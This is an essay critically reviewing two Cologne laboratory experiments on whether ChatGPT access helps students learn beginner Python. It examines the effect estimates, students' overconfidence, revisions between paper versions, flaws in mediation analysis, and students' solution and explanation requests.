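Laboratory experiments avoid many of the problems that weaken evidence from whole courses, because researchers can see who uses an assistant, keep it away from the control group and make everyone take the test. Lehmann and colleagues ran two such experiments at the University of Cologne in June 2024, with 176 students in all. In their revised paper, they found that students with ChatGPT did slightly better on the post-test than students without it in both experiments, but by a margin that chance could easily produce. In the original version, they had reported a benefit in one of the experiments and drawn the opposite conclusion about which students gain most.

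### The lesson, the pay and the accident

The lesson covered the first steps in Python, such as printing text, handling strings (pieces of text) and writing if-statements, which run some code only when a condition holds. Students could move between its 24 parts in any order. They wrote their answers in a code editor and ran them as often as they liked, and the software displayed error messages and confirmed each correct solution. The control group therefore had a decent online lesson with instant feedback, so the experiments measure what ChatGPT adds to such a lesson.

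For students with access, the chat window was connected to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a generation older than the GPT-4 that Nie and colleagues had offered a year earlier. They could send it any messages, as often as they wanted. The laboratory's software and supervisors stopped everyone from opening other websites or using a phone, so the control group almost certainly worked without AI.

Students received 10 euros for taking part and one euro for each correct post-test answer, about 18 euros in total on average. Practice exercises earned nothing, so pasting in an answer from ChatGPT raised a student's pay only if she learned from it. In most courses, homework counts towards the grade, so a student gains something by pasting in an answer she doesn't understand. The payment rule may have made ChatGPT less tempting as a shortcut than it is in ordinary homework, and harm less likely to appear.

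Lehmann and colleagues excluded students who did not finish and those who solved the last post-test question, which needed concepts that the lesson did not teach. The second rule was meant to remove people who already knew Python. Because it relies on a test taken after the lesson, it would also have removed any beginner who had picked up the extra concepts from ChatGPT. Few beginners can have got that far in 45 minutes, so the effect on the results is probably small. The first experiment ended up with 107 students, 56 with access to ChatGPT and 51 without.

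While running the experiment, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's software blocked copying and pasting, which nobody had intended. Students who wanted ChatGPT to do an exercise had to retype the task into the chat and then type the reply into the editor. To save time, several shortened or paraphrased the task incorrectly and received wrong answers. Lehmann and colleagues suspected that the block had discouraged the students who most wanted finished solutions, and had therefore hidden much of ChatGPT's effect, good or bad.

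So the researchers ran the experiment again with copy and paste enabled. They first registered revised versions of their two opposing predictions, which now assumed that students could paste, and added a third, that students would use ChatGPT more. The analysis included 69 students, 38 with access to ChatGPT and 31 without. Students did use ChatGPT more, and most of their messages were requests for solutions.

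### Scores in each phase

The table gives the average number of questions or exercises that students solved, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | No pasting: ChatGPT | No pasting: control | Pasting: ChatGPT | Pasting: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | 51 | 38 | 31 |
| Pre-test (of 20) | 3.6 (3.5) | 3.1 (3.0) | 3.7 (3.9) | 2.6 (2.4) |
| Practice exercises (of 24) | 16.3 (4.8) | 15.1 (3.8) | 18.0 (4.8) | 14.3 (5.0) |
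| Post-test (of 20) | 9.0 (4.7) | 7.9 (4.2) | 8.8 (5.1) | 6.8 (4.4) |
| Gain from pre-test to post-test | 5.4 (3.5) | 4.8 (3.3) | 5.0 (3.5) | 4.2 (3.5) |

ChatGPT barely helped students who could not paste, even during practice (p = .18). Students who could paste solved 3.7 more exercises with ChatGPT's help than the control group did without it (p = .002), a lead of about 0.76 SD. That is less than half the lead that Codex gave the children on their writing tasks.

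On the post-test, students whose lesson included ChatGPT scored higher by 1.1 questions in the experiment without pasting and by 2.0 in the experiment with pasting. But they had also scored higher on the pre-test, by 0.5 and 1.1 questions, before using ChatGPT. Comparing gains instead of final scores reduces the leads to 0.6 questions (p = .38) and 0.8 questions (p = .31).

Subtracting the pre-test score corrects for only one chance difference between two small groups. Lehmann and colleagues therefore also used regression, which estimates how far apart the groups would have been if they had matched on pre-test score, programming experience and other recorded traits. In the revised paper, the adjusted effect of access on the post-test is 0.40 questions without pasting (standard error 0.71) and 0.96 questions with it (standard error 0.91).

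### How much benefit or harm the results leave possible

These standard errors give rough 95% intervals of −1.0 to +1.8 questions for the experiment without pasting and −0.8 to +2.7 for the one with pasting.

Both intervals include effects large enough to matter to a teacher. Without ChatGPT, 45 minutes of lesson time raised students' scores by 4.8 questions in one experiment and 4.2 in the other. At the bottom of either interval, access to ChatGPT would have reduced what students learned by about a fifth. At the top, it would have increased what they learned by over a third in the experiment without pasting and by nearly two thirds in the experiment with pasting.

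Lehmann and colleagues write in the revised abstract that they "find no effect" on overall learning, but "no detectable effect" would be more accurate. An experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.0 questions in the experiment without pasting and 2.5 in the one with it. ChatGPT would have had to increase what students learned by roughly 40 to 60 per cent for either experiment to be likely to detect the effect.

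Both intervals lie mostly above zero, however. Suppose one question is the smallest difference that matters. The narrower 90% intervals that Halsey recommends for this check run from about −0.8 to 1.6 questions and from −0.6 to 2.5. Both exclude a loss of one question and include a gain of one. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that access to ChatGPT did no serious harm in this setting, but poor evidence that it didn't help.

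The average of the two effects, with more weight on the more precise one, is a gain of 0.6 questions (95% interval −0.5 to 1.7). That is about 0.13 SD, with an interval from −0.1 to nearly 0.4. The interval includes both Kraft's median of 0.10 SD for education trials and the 0.29 SD for human tutoring. But the average assumes that ChatGPT has the same effect whether or not students can paste, which the researchers doubted.

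Students averaged seven to nine correct answers out of 20, so the test left room for a gain to show, unlike the Code in Place exam. But there was no retention test. Students took the post-test straight after the lesson and went home after about 90 minutes, so the experiments do not show whether the group with ChatGPT forgot more or less over the following week.

### Students with ChatGPT felt they had learned more

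After the post-test, students rated how much they had learned on a five-point scale. In the original paper, Lehmann and colleagues analysed the ratings from the experiment that allowed pasting. The ratings correlated moderately with students' actual gains (0.52). But among students with the same gain, those who had access to ChatGPT rated their learning 0.53 points higher (standard error 0.27, p = .049).

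In the same analysis, each extra question a student gained was associated with a rating about 0.17 points higher. Access to ChatGPT therefore raised the ratings by about as much as three more correct answers would have, which is most of what the control group gained in the whole lesson.

The students had some reason to feel that way. They had solved nearly four more exercises than the control group, and the software had marked each solution correct. It is more surprising that they still felt that way after working alone on a 20-minute post-test. Lehmann and colleagues warn that students may overestimate their abilities after learning with an LLM. A student who does so before an exam is likely to stop revising too early.

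The finding is fragile, though. The p-value is only just under .05, with only 69 students, and a 20-question test is an imprecise measure of learning. If students with ChatGPT did learn a little more, their scores would miss some of the gain but their ratings might reflect it, and the analysis would then count an accurate judgement as overconfidence. The overestimate was prominent in the original abstract but is absent from the revised one.

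### Why the original and revised papers disagree

The original paper also reported a more encouraging main result for the experiment with pasting: an adjusted effect of 1.89 questions (standard error 0.87, p = .033), which Lehmann and colleagues took as support for the prediction that access helps. In the revision the estimate is 0.96 and no longer significant. The number of students is the same in both versions, so the estimate probably changed because the revision adjusts for more traits. The original regression used gender, coding experience, Python experience, previous use of ChatGPT and the pre-test score. The revised paper adds age, average grade, level of study, study habits and how often students used LLMs.

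More than half of the original 1.89 came from the adjustment. The plain difference in gains was only 0.8 questions, and the published averages and coefficients are enough to reconstruct roughly where the rest came from:

- Men gained more than women with similar scores and experience, and only 32 per cent of the students with ChatGPT were men, against 55 per cent of the control group. Adjusting for that added about 0.4 questions.
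- Students who started with higher pre-test scores tended to gain less, and the ChatGPT group had started higher, which added another 0.3.
- The remaining traits together added about 0.3.

Controlling for some of the traits in the longer list should pull the estimate back down. The students with ChatGPT happened to be younger and to have better average grades (1.85 against 2.13 on the German scale, where 1 is best). If students like these learn faster anyway, an analysis that ignores grades and age would wrongly attribute part of their lead to ChatGPT.

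Neither list of traits is wrong, but with 38 students in one group and 31 in the other, the choice between them halves the estimate and determines whether it is significant. The choice would hardly matter in a trial with thousands of students, because random assignment would have balanced the groups on all the traits. The experiment without pasting was larger and better balanced, and its estimate changed much less, from 0.60 to 0.40.

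The two versions differ most on prior knowledge. In the original abstract, students without prior knowledge of the subject gain more from access to an LLM, whereas in the revised one, LLMs widen the gap between students with low and high prior knowledge.

The original claim came only from the experiment that allowed pasting. Lehmann and colleagues looked for differences in the effect of ChatGPT across the traits they had recorded and reported the notable ones. This kind of search tends to turn up some patterns by chance. They split the 69 students in two ways, by whether they reported any Python experience and by whether they had solved more than four pre-test questions, since a complete beginner could work out the first four. With both splits, access to ChatGPT helped the beginners and, if anything, hurt the others.

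The regression behind this picture is hard to interpret because its coefficients overlap. One is for access to ChatGPT in general, and the other two are for access among students with and without Python experience. Every student belongs to one of those two groups, so the software could have divided the effect among the three coefficients in any number of ways. It gave 0.49 for access in general, 2.07 for beginners and −1.58 for the rest. Adding the general coefficient to each of the others gives the effect for each group, a gain of about 2.6 questions for beginners and a loss of about 1.1 for students with some Python experience. The published p-values (.013 and .19) are for the separate coefficients, so they do not test either of these effects. Since 80 per cent of the 69 students had never used Python, the estimated loss is based on about 14 people, some with access and some without.

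For the revised paper, Lehmann and colleagues analysed all 176 students from both experiments and found the opposite pattern. They describe this analysis as exploratory, meaning that they had not registered it in advance. The most notable changes were the addition of 107 students, none of whom could paste, and a longer list of traits. Either might have been enough to reverse the earlier result, which depended on so few people. The revised finding deserves more weight because it uses more than twice as many students, but it could also reverse with further changes.

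Anyone who looks the paper up can easily come away with the wrong version. Stanford University's online catalogue entry for *AI meets classroom when do large language models harm learning* puts an AI-written summary of the revised findings directly above the original abstract. According to the summary, LLMs helped students with more prior knowledge and harmed those with less, but according to the original abstract, students without prior knowledge gained more. The summary also goes further than the revised abstract, which mentions only a wider gap, and a gap can widen when everybody gains and the stronger students gain most.

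There seems to be no journal version that would settle which account is final. Philipp Cornelius's publication lists at Rotterdam School of Management and its parent, Erasmus University Rotterdam, don't include one, but they also omit the preprint, so they may be out of date. For now, the revised preprint is the version to cite.

Its finding on prior knowledge matches the trial with children, in which only those who already knew some Scratch appeared to benefit from Codex. Seeing the same pattern in two separate groups of learners is better evidence than seeing it in one. But in both cases the researchers found the pattern by dividing a small sample after the fact, and detecting a difference between subgroups takes far more people than the main comparison does. If the Cologne students were split into equal halves by prior knowledge, the standard error of the difference between the two halves'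 effects would be roughly 1.1 questions, about twice that of the overall effect. With 176 students, the study would be likely to detect a difference only if ChatGPT's effect on the stronger half exceeded its effect on the weaker half by about three questions.

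## Separating topics covered from topics understood

If students with ChatGPT cover more topics but understand each one less well, the two effects can cancel out and leave a total effect near zero. Lehmann and colleagues estimated the two effects separately, and the results of both Cologne experiments fit this pattern. But the estimates for understanding are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the method could produce negative estimates even if ChatGPT had harmed nobody's understanding.

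### How the split works

Lehmann and colleagues define learning as the difference between what a student knows before and after a lesson. They treat it as a combination of topic volume, which is how many topics she gets through in the time available, and understanding, which is how well she grasps each one. A student who covers ten topics and masters half of them has learned about as much as one who covers five and masters them all. The researchers compare this to economists' distinction between years of schooling and school quality, though theirs applies to one student working through one lesson.

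They measure volume by how many of the 24 practice exercises a student solved. They cannot observe understanding directly, so they calculate the effect of access on the post-test while holding the number of solved exercises constant. They write that any remaining effect "must be due to subjects' increased understanding".

The calculation uses three regressions. Each adjusts for the students' recorded traits, which the equations below leave out. "Access" is 1 for students with ChatGPT and 0 for the control group.

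1. Post-test score = constant + T × access
2. Post-test score = constant + D × access + V × exercises solved
3. Exercises solved = constant + E × access

T is the total effect of access, and E is the number of extra exercises that students solve because they have it. V, the value of an exercise, is the average number of additional post-test questions a student answers for each extra exercise she solved. D is the effect of access with the number of exercises solved held fixed, which Lehmann and colleagues interpret as the effect on understanding.

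Substituting the third equation into the second gives an identity:

T = D + (V × E)

The total effect is the effect with exercises held fixed, plus the value of one exercise times the number of extra exercises. Researchers call this split mediation analysis because it treats the solved exercises as a mediator, a variable through which access affects the test. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, credit its popularity to a 1986 paper by the psychologists Baron and Kenny. They also note that an effect through the mediator can exist when the total effect is zero, if the direct effect offsets it. It was therefore reasonable for the Cologne researchers to continue their analysis after a null result on the post-test.

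The table shows their estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| | No pasting | Pasting |
|---|---|---|
| T: total effect on the post-test (questions) | 0.396 (0.713) | 0.959 (0.912) |
| D: effect with exercises held fixed (questions) | −0.276 (0.474) | −0.651 (0.705) |
| V: post-test questions per exercise solved | 0.812 (0.073) | 0.616 (0.087) |
| E: extra exercises solved | 0.828 (0.662) | 2.614 (1.020) |

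The identity then works out as follows:

- Without pasting: −0.276 + 0.812 × 0.828 = 0.396
- With pasting: −0.651 + 0.616 × 2.614 = 0.959

If we take the estimates at face value, students who could paste gained about 1.6 post-test questions by getting through more exercises and lost about 0.65 by understanding each topic less well.

The value of an exercise differs reliably from zero in both experiments, but the number of extra exercises does so only in the experiment with pasting (p = .013, against .21 without it). Multiplying the two terms and combining their standard errors gives a volume gain of 1.6 questions with pasting (rough 95% interval 0.3 to 2.9) and 0.7 questions without it (−0.4 to 1.7).

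The estimated effects on understanding are negative in both experiments but not significant in either (p = .56 and .36). Their intervals run from about −1.2 to 0.7 questions without pasting and from −2.1 to 0.8 with it. Even if the method were sound, these data would not show that ChatGPT reduced understanding. Lehmann and colleagues write in their discussion that neither volume nor understanding changes when students have access to an LLM. For understanding, this again treats a null result as evidence of no effect. For volume, it conflicts with their own result from the experiment with pasting.

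### Comparing unlike students

Lehmann and colleagues randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, but not the number of exercises each student solved. Holding that number fixed means comparing, say, a student who solved 18 exercises with ChatGPT to a control student with the same recorded traits who solved 18 without it. The control student is probably the quicker or more determined learner, so she would be likely to do better on the post-test even if ChatGPT had no effect on understanding.

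Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary civics class that a school offers to randomly chosen students to encourage them to vote. After the class ends, researchers compare students who took it with students who did not, looking only at those with little interest in politics. Those who took the class are the students it failed to interest, and few of them would ever vote. Those who did not take it include many whom the class would have interested in politics. The class can therefore appear to reduce voting even if it does not.

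The same researchers use a real experiment with about 1,200 people to show how much an estimate can change after adjusting for something the treatment affected. They told some participants that Donald Trump had named a Colorado judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. They then adjusted for how far participants thought the judge's politics were from their own, which the news itself had changed. The estimated effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer significant. The news now appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among participants who saw themselves as close to the judge and to lower it by 0.46 points among the rest.

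Textbooks warn against adjusting for variables that the treatment can affect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this "almost always a bad idea", and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the rule of thumb back to 1957. Even so, Montgomery and colleagues found some form of the practice in 35 of 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014.

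The rule applies most directly to researchers who want the total effect. Lehmann and colleagues report that effect separately, without the adjustment, and deliberately remove the part that runs through exercises. When a linear model like theirs adjusts for a mediator, the estimate changes partly because the path through the mediator is blocked and partly because of unintended bias. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) separates these two changes. Lehmann and colleagues want only the first, but their estimate of understanding contains both.

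### Two invented students

Suppose Anna learns at an ordinary pace and Ben picks things up quickly. For both, each exercise solved adds half a question to their post-test score. After the same number of exercises, Ben would answer two more questions correctly than Anna, because he remembers more of what he reads. In 45 minutes without ChatGPT, Anna solves 14 exercises and Ben solves 18. With ChatGPT, each solves four more and learns as much from every exercise as before.

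| | Exercises solved | Post-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna without ChatGPT | 14 | 7 |
| Anna with ChatGPT | 18 | 9 |
| Ben without ChatGPT | 18 | 11 |
| Ben with ChatGPT | 22 | 13 |

ChatGPT raises both scores by two questions, and the whole gain comes from the volume of topics covered. In the true split, volume contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 questions and everything else contributes 0.

In a large hypothetical trial, half the students are like Anna and half are like Ben. Researchers randomly give half of each kind access to ChatGPT, but cannot tell the two kinds apart. Among students who solved 18 exercises, those with ChatGPT are all like Anna and score 9, while those without it are all like Ben and score 11. The regression therefore estimates that ChatGPT lowers scores by 2 when exercises are held fixed. It also estimates that each exercise adds one question to the score, when it really adds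 half a question. This is because, in each group, the students who solved four more exercises scored four questions higher, partly because they were like Ben. The identity still holds, since −2 + 1 × 4 = 2. The researchers would report that ChatGPT increased the number of exercises solved but damaged understanding, although every student understood every topic as well as before.

The identity holds by algebra for any set of numbers, so it cannot show whether the method is right. Comparing the two groups' slopes would not reveal the mistake either, because in both groups each extra exercise goes with exactly one more question.

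The example assumes that students learn from the exercises they solve with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT simply writes the four extra solutions and the students learn nothing from them, Anna scores 7 and Ben scores 11 with or without it. The total effect is zero, which the regression splits into −4 for understanding and 1 × 4 for volume. Lehmann and colleagues could fairly say that these students understand a smaller share of the topics they covered, but the students know exactly as much as they would have without ChatGPT. A teacher who hears that ChatGPT reduced understanding would expect them to know less.

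### How much this could matter in Cologne

The remainder measures understanding only if a condition that Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability holds. The condition has two parts. The first is that access is as good as random, which the design guarantees. The second is that, among students in the same group with the same recorded traits, the number of exercises solved is also as good as random. This means that no factor Lehmann and colleagues left unrecorded can influence both a student's progress through the lesson and her post-test score. Imai and colleagues prove that the data cannot confirm that no such factor exists. In a linear model without the assumption, the results are compatible with any value of the effect through exercises solved.

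The Cologne estimates may overstate how much students learn from each exercise. In the experiment without pasting, each extra exercise solved was associated with 0.81 more correct answers on the post-test. The post-test had 20 questions for 24 exercises, so a student who remembered everything she practised would gain only about 0.83 per exercise. The control group averaged about half a correct post-test answer per exercise solved, and had gained only about 0.3 per exercise since the pre-test. Later exercises may teach more than the early ones, some of which a beginner could guess. Even so, 0.81 is very high for the effect of a single exercise, and it probably partly reflects that quick learners both solve more exercises and score higher on the post-test.

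Overestimating the value of an exercise makes the volume term too high and the understanding term too low, because the two must add up to the total effect. Given the published total effects and extra exercises, the understanding term would be zero if an exercise were really worth 0.48 questions in the experiment without pasting and 0.37 in the one with it. If an exercise were worth 0.3 questions, the gain per exercise among control students, ChatGPT would have improved understanding slightly in both experiments, by 0.1 to 0.2 questions. The value of an exercise could also be too low, because estimates tend to shrink when they rely on a rough measure, and exercises solved are a rough measure of topics covered.

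Imai and colleagues suggest calculating how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to overturn a result. In their example, 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which presented it as either a free speech issue or a threat to public order. The experimenters had concluded that the report changed students' tolerance for the Klan by changing how much they cared about order. That conclusion would reverse only if the unexplained parts of concern for order and tolerance had a correlation below −0.68.

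The Cologne paper's published figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Correlations of about 0.43 without pasting and 0.36 with it would reduce the negative understanding estimates to zero. To produce correlations that large, a single unrecorded trait would have to explain about 40 per cent of the remaining variation in both exercises and test scores. That is a lot for one trait, but several could contribute, including quickness, effort on the day and command of English. Some students asked ChatGPT to translate words from the lesson into German, and the researchers did not record how well anyone read English.

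In the experiment without pasting, access to ChatGPT did not significantly change how many exercises students solved. This null result does not establish that preventing pasting is safer, and Montgomery and colleagues point out that the effect may differ from person to person. ChatGPT may have helped some students move faster while others lost time retyping questions into it.

The assumption matters most for a claim about weaker students. In their introduction, Lehmann and colleagues write that LLMs harm the learning of students with less prior knowledge. The evidence comes from a regression on all 176 students, split at the median pre-test score. Among the lower-scoring students, access reduced understanding by 0.950 questions (p = .043). But they also solved 1.355 more exercises with ChatGPT, each worth 0.733 questions, so the total effect of access on their post-test scores was −0.950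 + 0.733 × 1.355 = 0.043 questions, with a rough 95% interval from −1.3 to 1.4.

So the weaker students did not do detectably worse on the test with ChatGPT than without it. The harm appears only after the researchers hold exercises fixed. Their finding that ChatGPT widened the gap between stronger and weaker students does not depend on that adjustment. The total effect for students in the upper half was 2.6 questions, and the unadjusted difference between the halves was significant (p = .028). This finding is exploratory, but random assignment supports it and does not support the claim of harm.

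### What counts as a covered topic

The number of exercises solved is an imperfect measure of how many topics a student covered. The software counted an exercise as solved when the code was correct, whether the student or ChatGPT had written it. A control student who read the explanation of if-statements and studied the example but failed the exercise would be counted as if she had never reached the topic. ChatGPT therefore probably raised the number of exercises solved more than the number of topics studied.

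The regression also assumes that an exercise has the same value in both groups, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own framework. If ChatGPT reduces how well students understand each topic, they should learn less from each exercise, so each one should be worth less. Suppose an exercise is worth 0.5 questions without ChatGPT and 0.4 with it. The loss is then one question after ten exercises and two after twenty, so no single number describes the effect on understanding.

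Imai and colleagues relax the assumption by adding a term for access multiplied by exercises solved, which gives each group its own slope. The identity then has two versions, because researchers can value the extra exercises at either group's slope. The published slopes are 0.67 questions per exercise among students with ChatGPT and 0.73 among all 176 students. The control group's slope is therefore probably somewhat higher than the ChatGPT group's, though the two regressions adjust for slightly different traits. With so few students, an estimate of the difference would be very imprecise.

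Many other papers have similar problems. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) calls it "assumption smuggling" when researchers present evidence that supports a claim only under strong assumptions they don't state, usually unintentionally. It singles out sections that try to explain why a treatment works. Lehmann and colleagues smuggle in an assumption when they equate the remainder with understanding, and they make the same adjustment when they estimate how copying and pasting affected understanding.

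Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, show how to analyse such data with weaker assumptions by asking an easier question. For the Cologne data, the question would be whether ChatGPT affected test scores only through the number of exercises solved. If so, access to ChatGPT should make no difference to the score of a student who would have solved the same number with or without it. Kwon and Roth derive patterns in the data that would contradict this, without assuming that the number of exercises solved is as good as randomly assigned.

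Kwon and Roth try the method on an experiment in Saudi Arabia, in which researchers told some men that other men were more open to women working than they had thought. More of these men signed their wives up for a job-search service, and more of the wives later applied for jobs. They show that the service cannot explain the whole effect on applications. Among women whose husbands would not have signed them up with or without the information, at least 11 per cent applied for jobs because of it.

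Applying this to the Cologne data would be harder. The simplest version of the method assumes that the treatment moves the mediator in one direction only, but ChatGPT may have slowed some students down. Kwon and Roth allow for this, but weaker assumptions make it harder to detect anything. With 69 or 107 students and as many as 25 possible exercise counts, there would also be few students at each count. The method also needs each student's results, not just the published averages.

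### Designs that would separate the two

A better experiment would help more than a better analysis. Researchers usually randomise only the treatment and then observe the mediator. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, show that with yes-or-no outcomes and mediators, this design cannot establish whether the effect through the mediator is positive or negative without added assumptions. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* likewise objects that using non-randomised data "breaks" the experiment.

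The simplest remedy is to prevent the assistant from changing how many topics students cover. The software could give every student the same 15 topics and three minutes on each, then move on automatically. Any difference on the post-test would then come from how much students learned from the same material in the same time. Contractor and Reyes had a related aim, to separate learning per hour from time spent, and fixed both the topic and the maximum study time in their experiment.

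This design measures ChatGPT's effect on understanding at a set pace, but not how much students benefit from covering topics faster. Researchers could estimate that benefit by also randomising the number of topics, giving some students in each group 12 and others 18. They could then estimate the effect of an extra topic from random assignment rather than by comparing quick and slow learners. This resembles what Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto call a parallel design, in which some participants are in an ordinary experiment and others are in one that also randomises the mediator, here the number of topics.

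They warn that the method works only if participants respond to an imposed value as they would to one they reached themselves. A student whom the software moves on after two and a half minutes may learn less than one who moves on when she feels ready. A gentler version would suggest moving on to randomly chosen students, who could ignore the suggestion. The results would then apply only to students whom the suggestion influenced. Either version needs many more students than the Cologne experiments had, because it splits them into more groups.

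**Randomising the kind of help.** Researchers could give one group an assistant that only explains, a second group an assistant that writes solutions, and a third group none. Knowledge at Wharton describes a trial of this kind with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey, who had an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints, or neither. Contractor and Reyes cite another, a 12-week chess programme in which one AI delivered tips at key moments and another also gave them on request. Such trials show which kind of help works better. Alone, they do not separate how many topics students cover from how well they understand them, because an assistant that only explains may also change a student's pace. Fixing the set of topics as well would solve this.

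Lehmann and colleagues come close to separating topics covered from topics understood in a robustness check. They calculate the share of post-test questions on the topics each student had covered that the student answered correctly. Compared with students without ChatGPT, this share was 3.4 percentage points lower for students using ChatGPT without pasting and 3.6 points lower for those using it with pasting. Neither difference was significant (p = .53 and .58), and the confidence intervals run from about −14 to 7 points and from about −17 to 9 points.

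This check does not require an exercise to have the same value for everyone, but it still compares students on different topics, because ChatGPT changed which ones they covered. ChatGPT probably added later, harder topics, including some whose exercises it had solved for students. The share would then fall even if students understood the early topics just as well. The scoring rule in the children's trial with Codex had a similar weakness.

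Researchers could make a safer comparison by choosing, before they collect any data, a set of early topics that nearly all students reach with or without an assistant. They would compare the groups' scores on those topics and count every student, including the few who did not get that far. The groups would differ only by chance and by access to the assistant, so lower scores with the assistant would mean a real loss of understanding. Scores on the late topics would show whether getting further helped, though they would reflect both how many students reached those topics and how well they understood them. Eight or ten questions on the early topics would measure each student's understanding less precisely than the full test. The Cologne researchers could already try a rough version, since each of their post-test questions matches a topic in the lesson.

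## Asking for solutions or asking for explanations

Lehmann and colleagues kept every message students sent to ChatGPT, but did not randomise the kind of help students got. In their revised paper, they argue that asking an assistant for solutions leads students to cover more topics but understand each one less well, while asking for explanations improves their understanding without helping them cover more topics. The messages are good evidence of what students wanted from ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence of how those requests affected learning, because students chose what to ask.

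### What the students asked for

The researchers read every message and sorted it by what the student seemed to want. A solution request contained a phrase such as "solve this task" or the text of the exercise. An explanation request asked about the material without asking for the answer, for example what Python's `str()` function does. Across both experiments, 54 per cent of messages asked for solutions and 24 per cent for explanations. The rest were mostly small talk, requests to translate English words into German, and questions that ChatGPT couldn't answer because it couldn't see the student's screen.

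Students sent many more messages in the second experiment, where they could paste. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages and shares.

| Students with ChatGPT | No pasting | Pasting |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per student | 4.45 | 7.71 |
| Share asking for solutions | 42% | 64% |
| Solution requests per student | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Explanation requests per student | 1.4 | 1.4 |

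Nearly all the extra messages were requests for solutions. This makes sense, because pasting an exercise into the chat is much faster than retyping it, whereas a question about a concept is short enough to type.

In the second experiment, a quarter of the students had ChatGPT generate solutions to more than a third of the exercises, and three students did so for more than half. In 42 per cent of solution requests, the student had not yet tried the exercise. Two students wrote afterwards that they had learned nothing because they had relied on ChatGPT too much. But the other 58 per cent of requests came after an attempt, so in many cases the student was stuck.

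Asking for solutions also worked unusually well in the Cologne exercises, since ChatGPT could solve all of them from the description. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) gave 37 students monitored access to ChatGPT for a programming exercise that it could not solve directly, so students had less reason to paste in the task and ask for a solution.

### What copy and paste changed

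To estimate how pasting affected learning, Lehmann and colleagues compared 56 students who had ChatGPT but could not paste with 38 who had it and could. Those who could paste solved 1.7 more practice exercises. Among students who had solved the same number of exercises, however, those who could paste answered 1.4 fewer post-test questions correctly (standard error 0.5 in the original paper). Each extra exercise went with about 0.7 more correct answers, so the 1.7 extra exercises offset about 1.2 of those 1.4 questions. Average post-test scores were 9.0 without pasting and 8.8 with it.

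The figure of 1.4 has the same weakness as the researchers' other estimates of understanding, because holding exercises fixed again compares unlike students. The researchers did not randomise pasting either. They ran the two experiments about three weeks apart with different students, and nobody in the earlier sessions could paste. The later students may have differed in relevant ways. For example, 7 of the 38 students with ChatGPT in the second experiment had never used such a tool, compared with 5 of the 56 in the first. In the original paper, first-time users asked for about six more solutions each than other students (p = .018). If that estimate is right, the larger share of first-time users explains about 0.6 of the 3.1 extra solution requests per student.

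Lehmann and colleagues checked whether the two sets of students differed by comparing their control groups, who had no ChatGPT and therefore little to paste. They found no significant difference, but the groups had only 51 and 31 students, and the later one solved 0.8 fewer exercises and scored 1.1 points lower on the post-test. If the students in the later sessions were a little weaker overall, comparing only the students with ChatGPT makes pasting look slightly worse than it was.

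A fairer comparison uses the ChatGPT group's lead over the control group within each experiment. Pasting increased that lead from 1.2 to 3.7 exercises solved, a difference of 2.5. The lead in gains from pre-test to post-test rose from 0.6 to 0.8 questions, a difference of 0.2. The result for questions is again consistent with no net change, but its 95% interval runs from about −1.9 to 2.3, so pasting could have substantially raised or lowered test gains.

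Microsoft (2025), in a review of research on generative AI and learning, recommends limiting copy and paste. The Cologne data support this advice only weakly. Students who could not paste asked for fewer solutions, but they did not learn detectably more. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *AI Goes to School* describes a later project by Lehmann's co-author Philipp Cornelius, of Rotterdam School of Management, on whether students hand in less AI-written work when they cannot copy and paste, or when teachers send them carefully worded messages. The project concerns written assignments and plagiarism, so it may not show how pasting affects people learning to program.

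### The estimated effect of each request

Lehmann and colleagues suspected that pasting reduced understanding because it led students to ask for more solutions, so they added the numbers of solution and explanation requests to the regression. The estimated loss from pasting shrank from 1.4 questions to 0.6. They write that the effect "vanishes" and give a p-value of .472, but that figure is the standard error in their table. The p-value should be about .18, and the 95% interval includes a loss of about 1.5 questions.

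In the same regression, each solution request was associated with 0.31 fewer correct answers on the post-test (standard error 0.06), and each explanation request with 0.25 more (standard error 0.12). The regression controls for the number of exercises solved.

As a robustness check in the revised paper, the researchers also adjusted for the total number of messages each student sent. The coefficient for solution requests was then no longer significant, and they say that the new variable "subsumes" the effect. This overstates the change. With the total held fixed, the coefficient measures the difference associated with sending a solution request in place of some other message. An additional solution request also raises the total by one, so the coefficient for total messages has to be added. The sums are −0.32 for a solution request and +0.26 for an explanation request, almost the same as before.

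The regressions that do not hold exercises fixed are closer to what a teacher would want to know, which is how students with different habits did on the test:

| One more request of this kind | Exercises held fixed | Exercises not held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Explanation | +0.26 | +0.04 |

Students who asked for more explanations scored about the same on the test as similar students who asked for fewer. Their scores were higher only after adjusting for the number of exercises solved, and they solved slightly fewer. Students who asked for more solutions scored lower, by 0.2 per request, but it is unclear whether this gap is statistically reliable, because its standard error cannot be calculated from the published coefficients alone.

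These comparisons are among the 94 students with access to ChatGPT, so random assignment does not rule out other differences between the students being compared. The regressions adjust for pre-test scores and reported experience, but not for how hard each student found those 45 minutes, and struggling students probably asked for more solutions.

There are signs that this matters. Each message that asked for neither a solution nor an explanation was associated with 0.23 fewer correct answers (standard error 0.18). That estimate could easily be due to chance, but it is slightly larger than the 0.20 for solution requests in the same regression, and asking what "concatenate" means in German is unlikely to lower anyone's score by that much.

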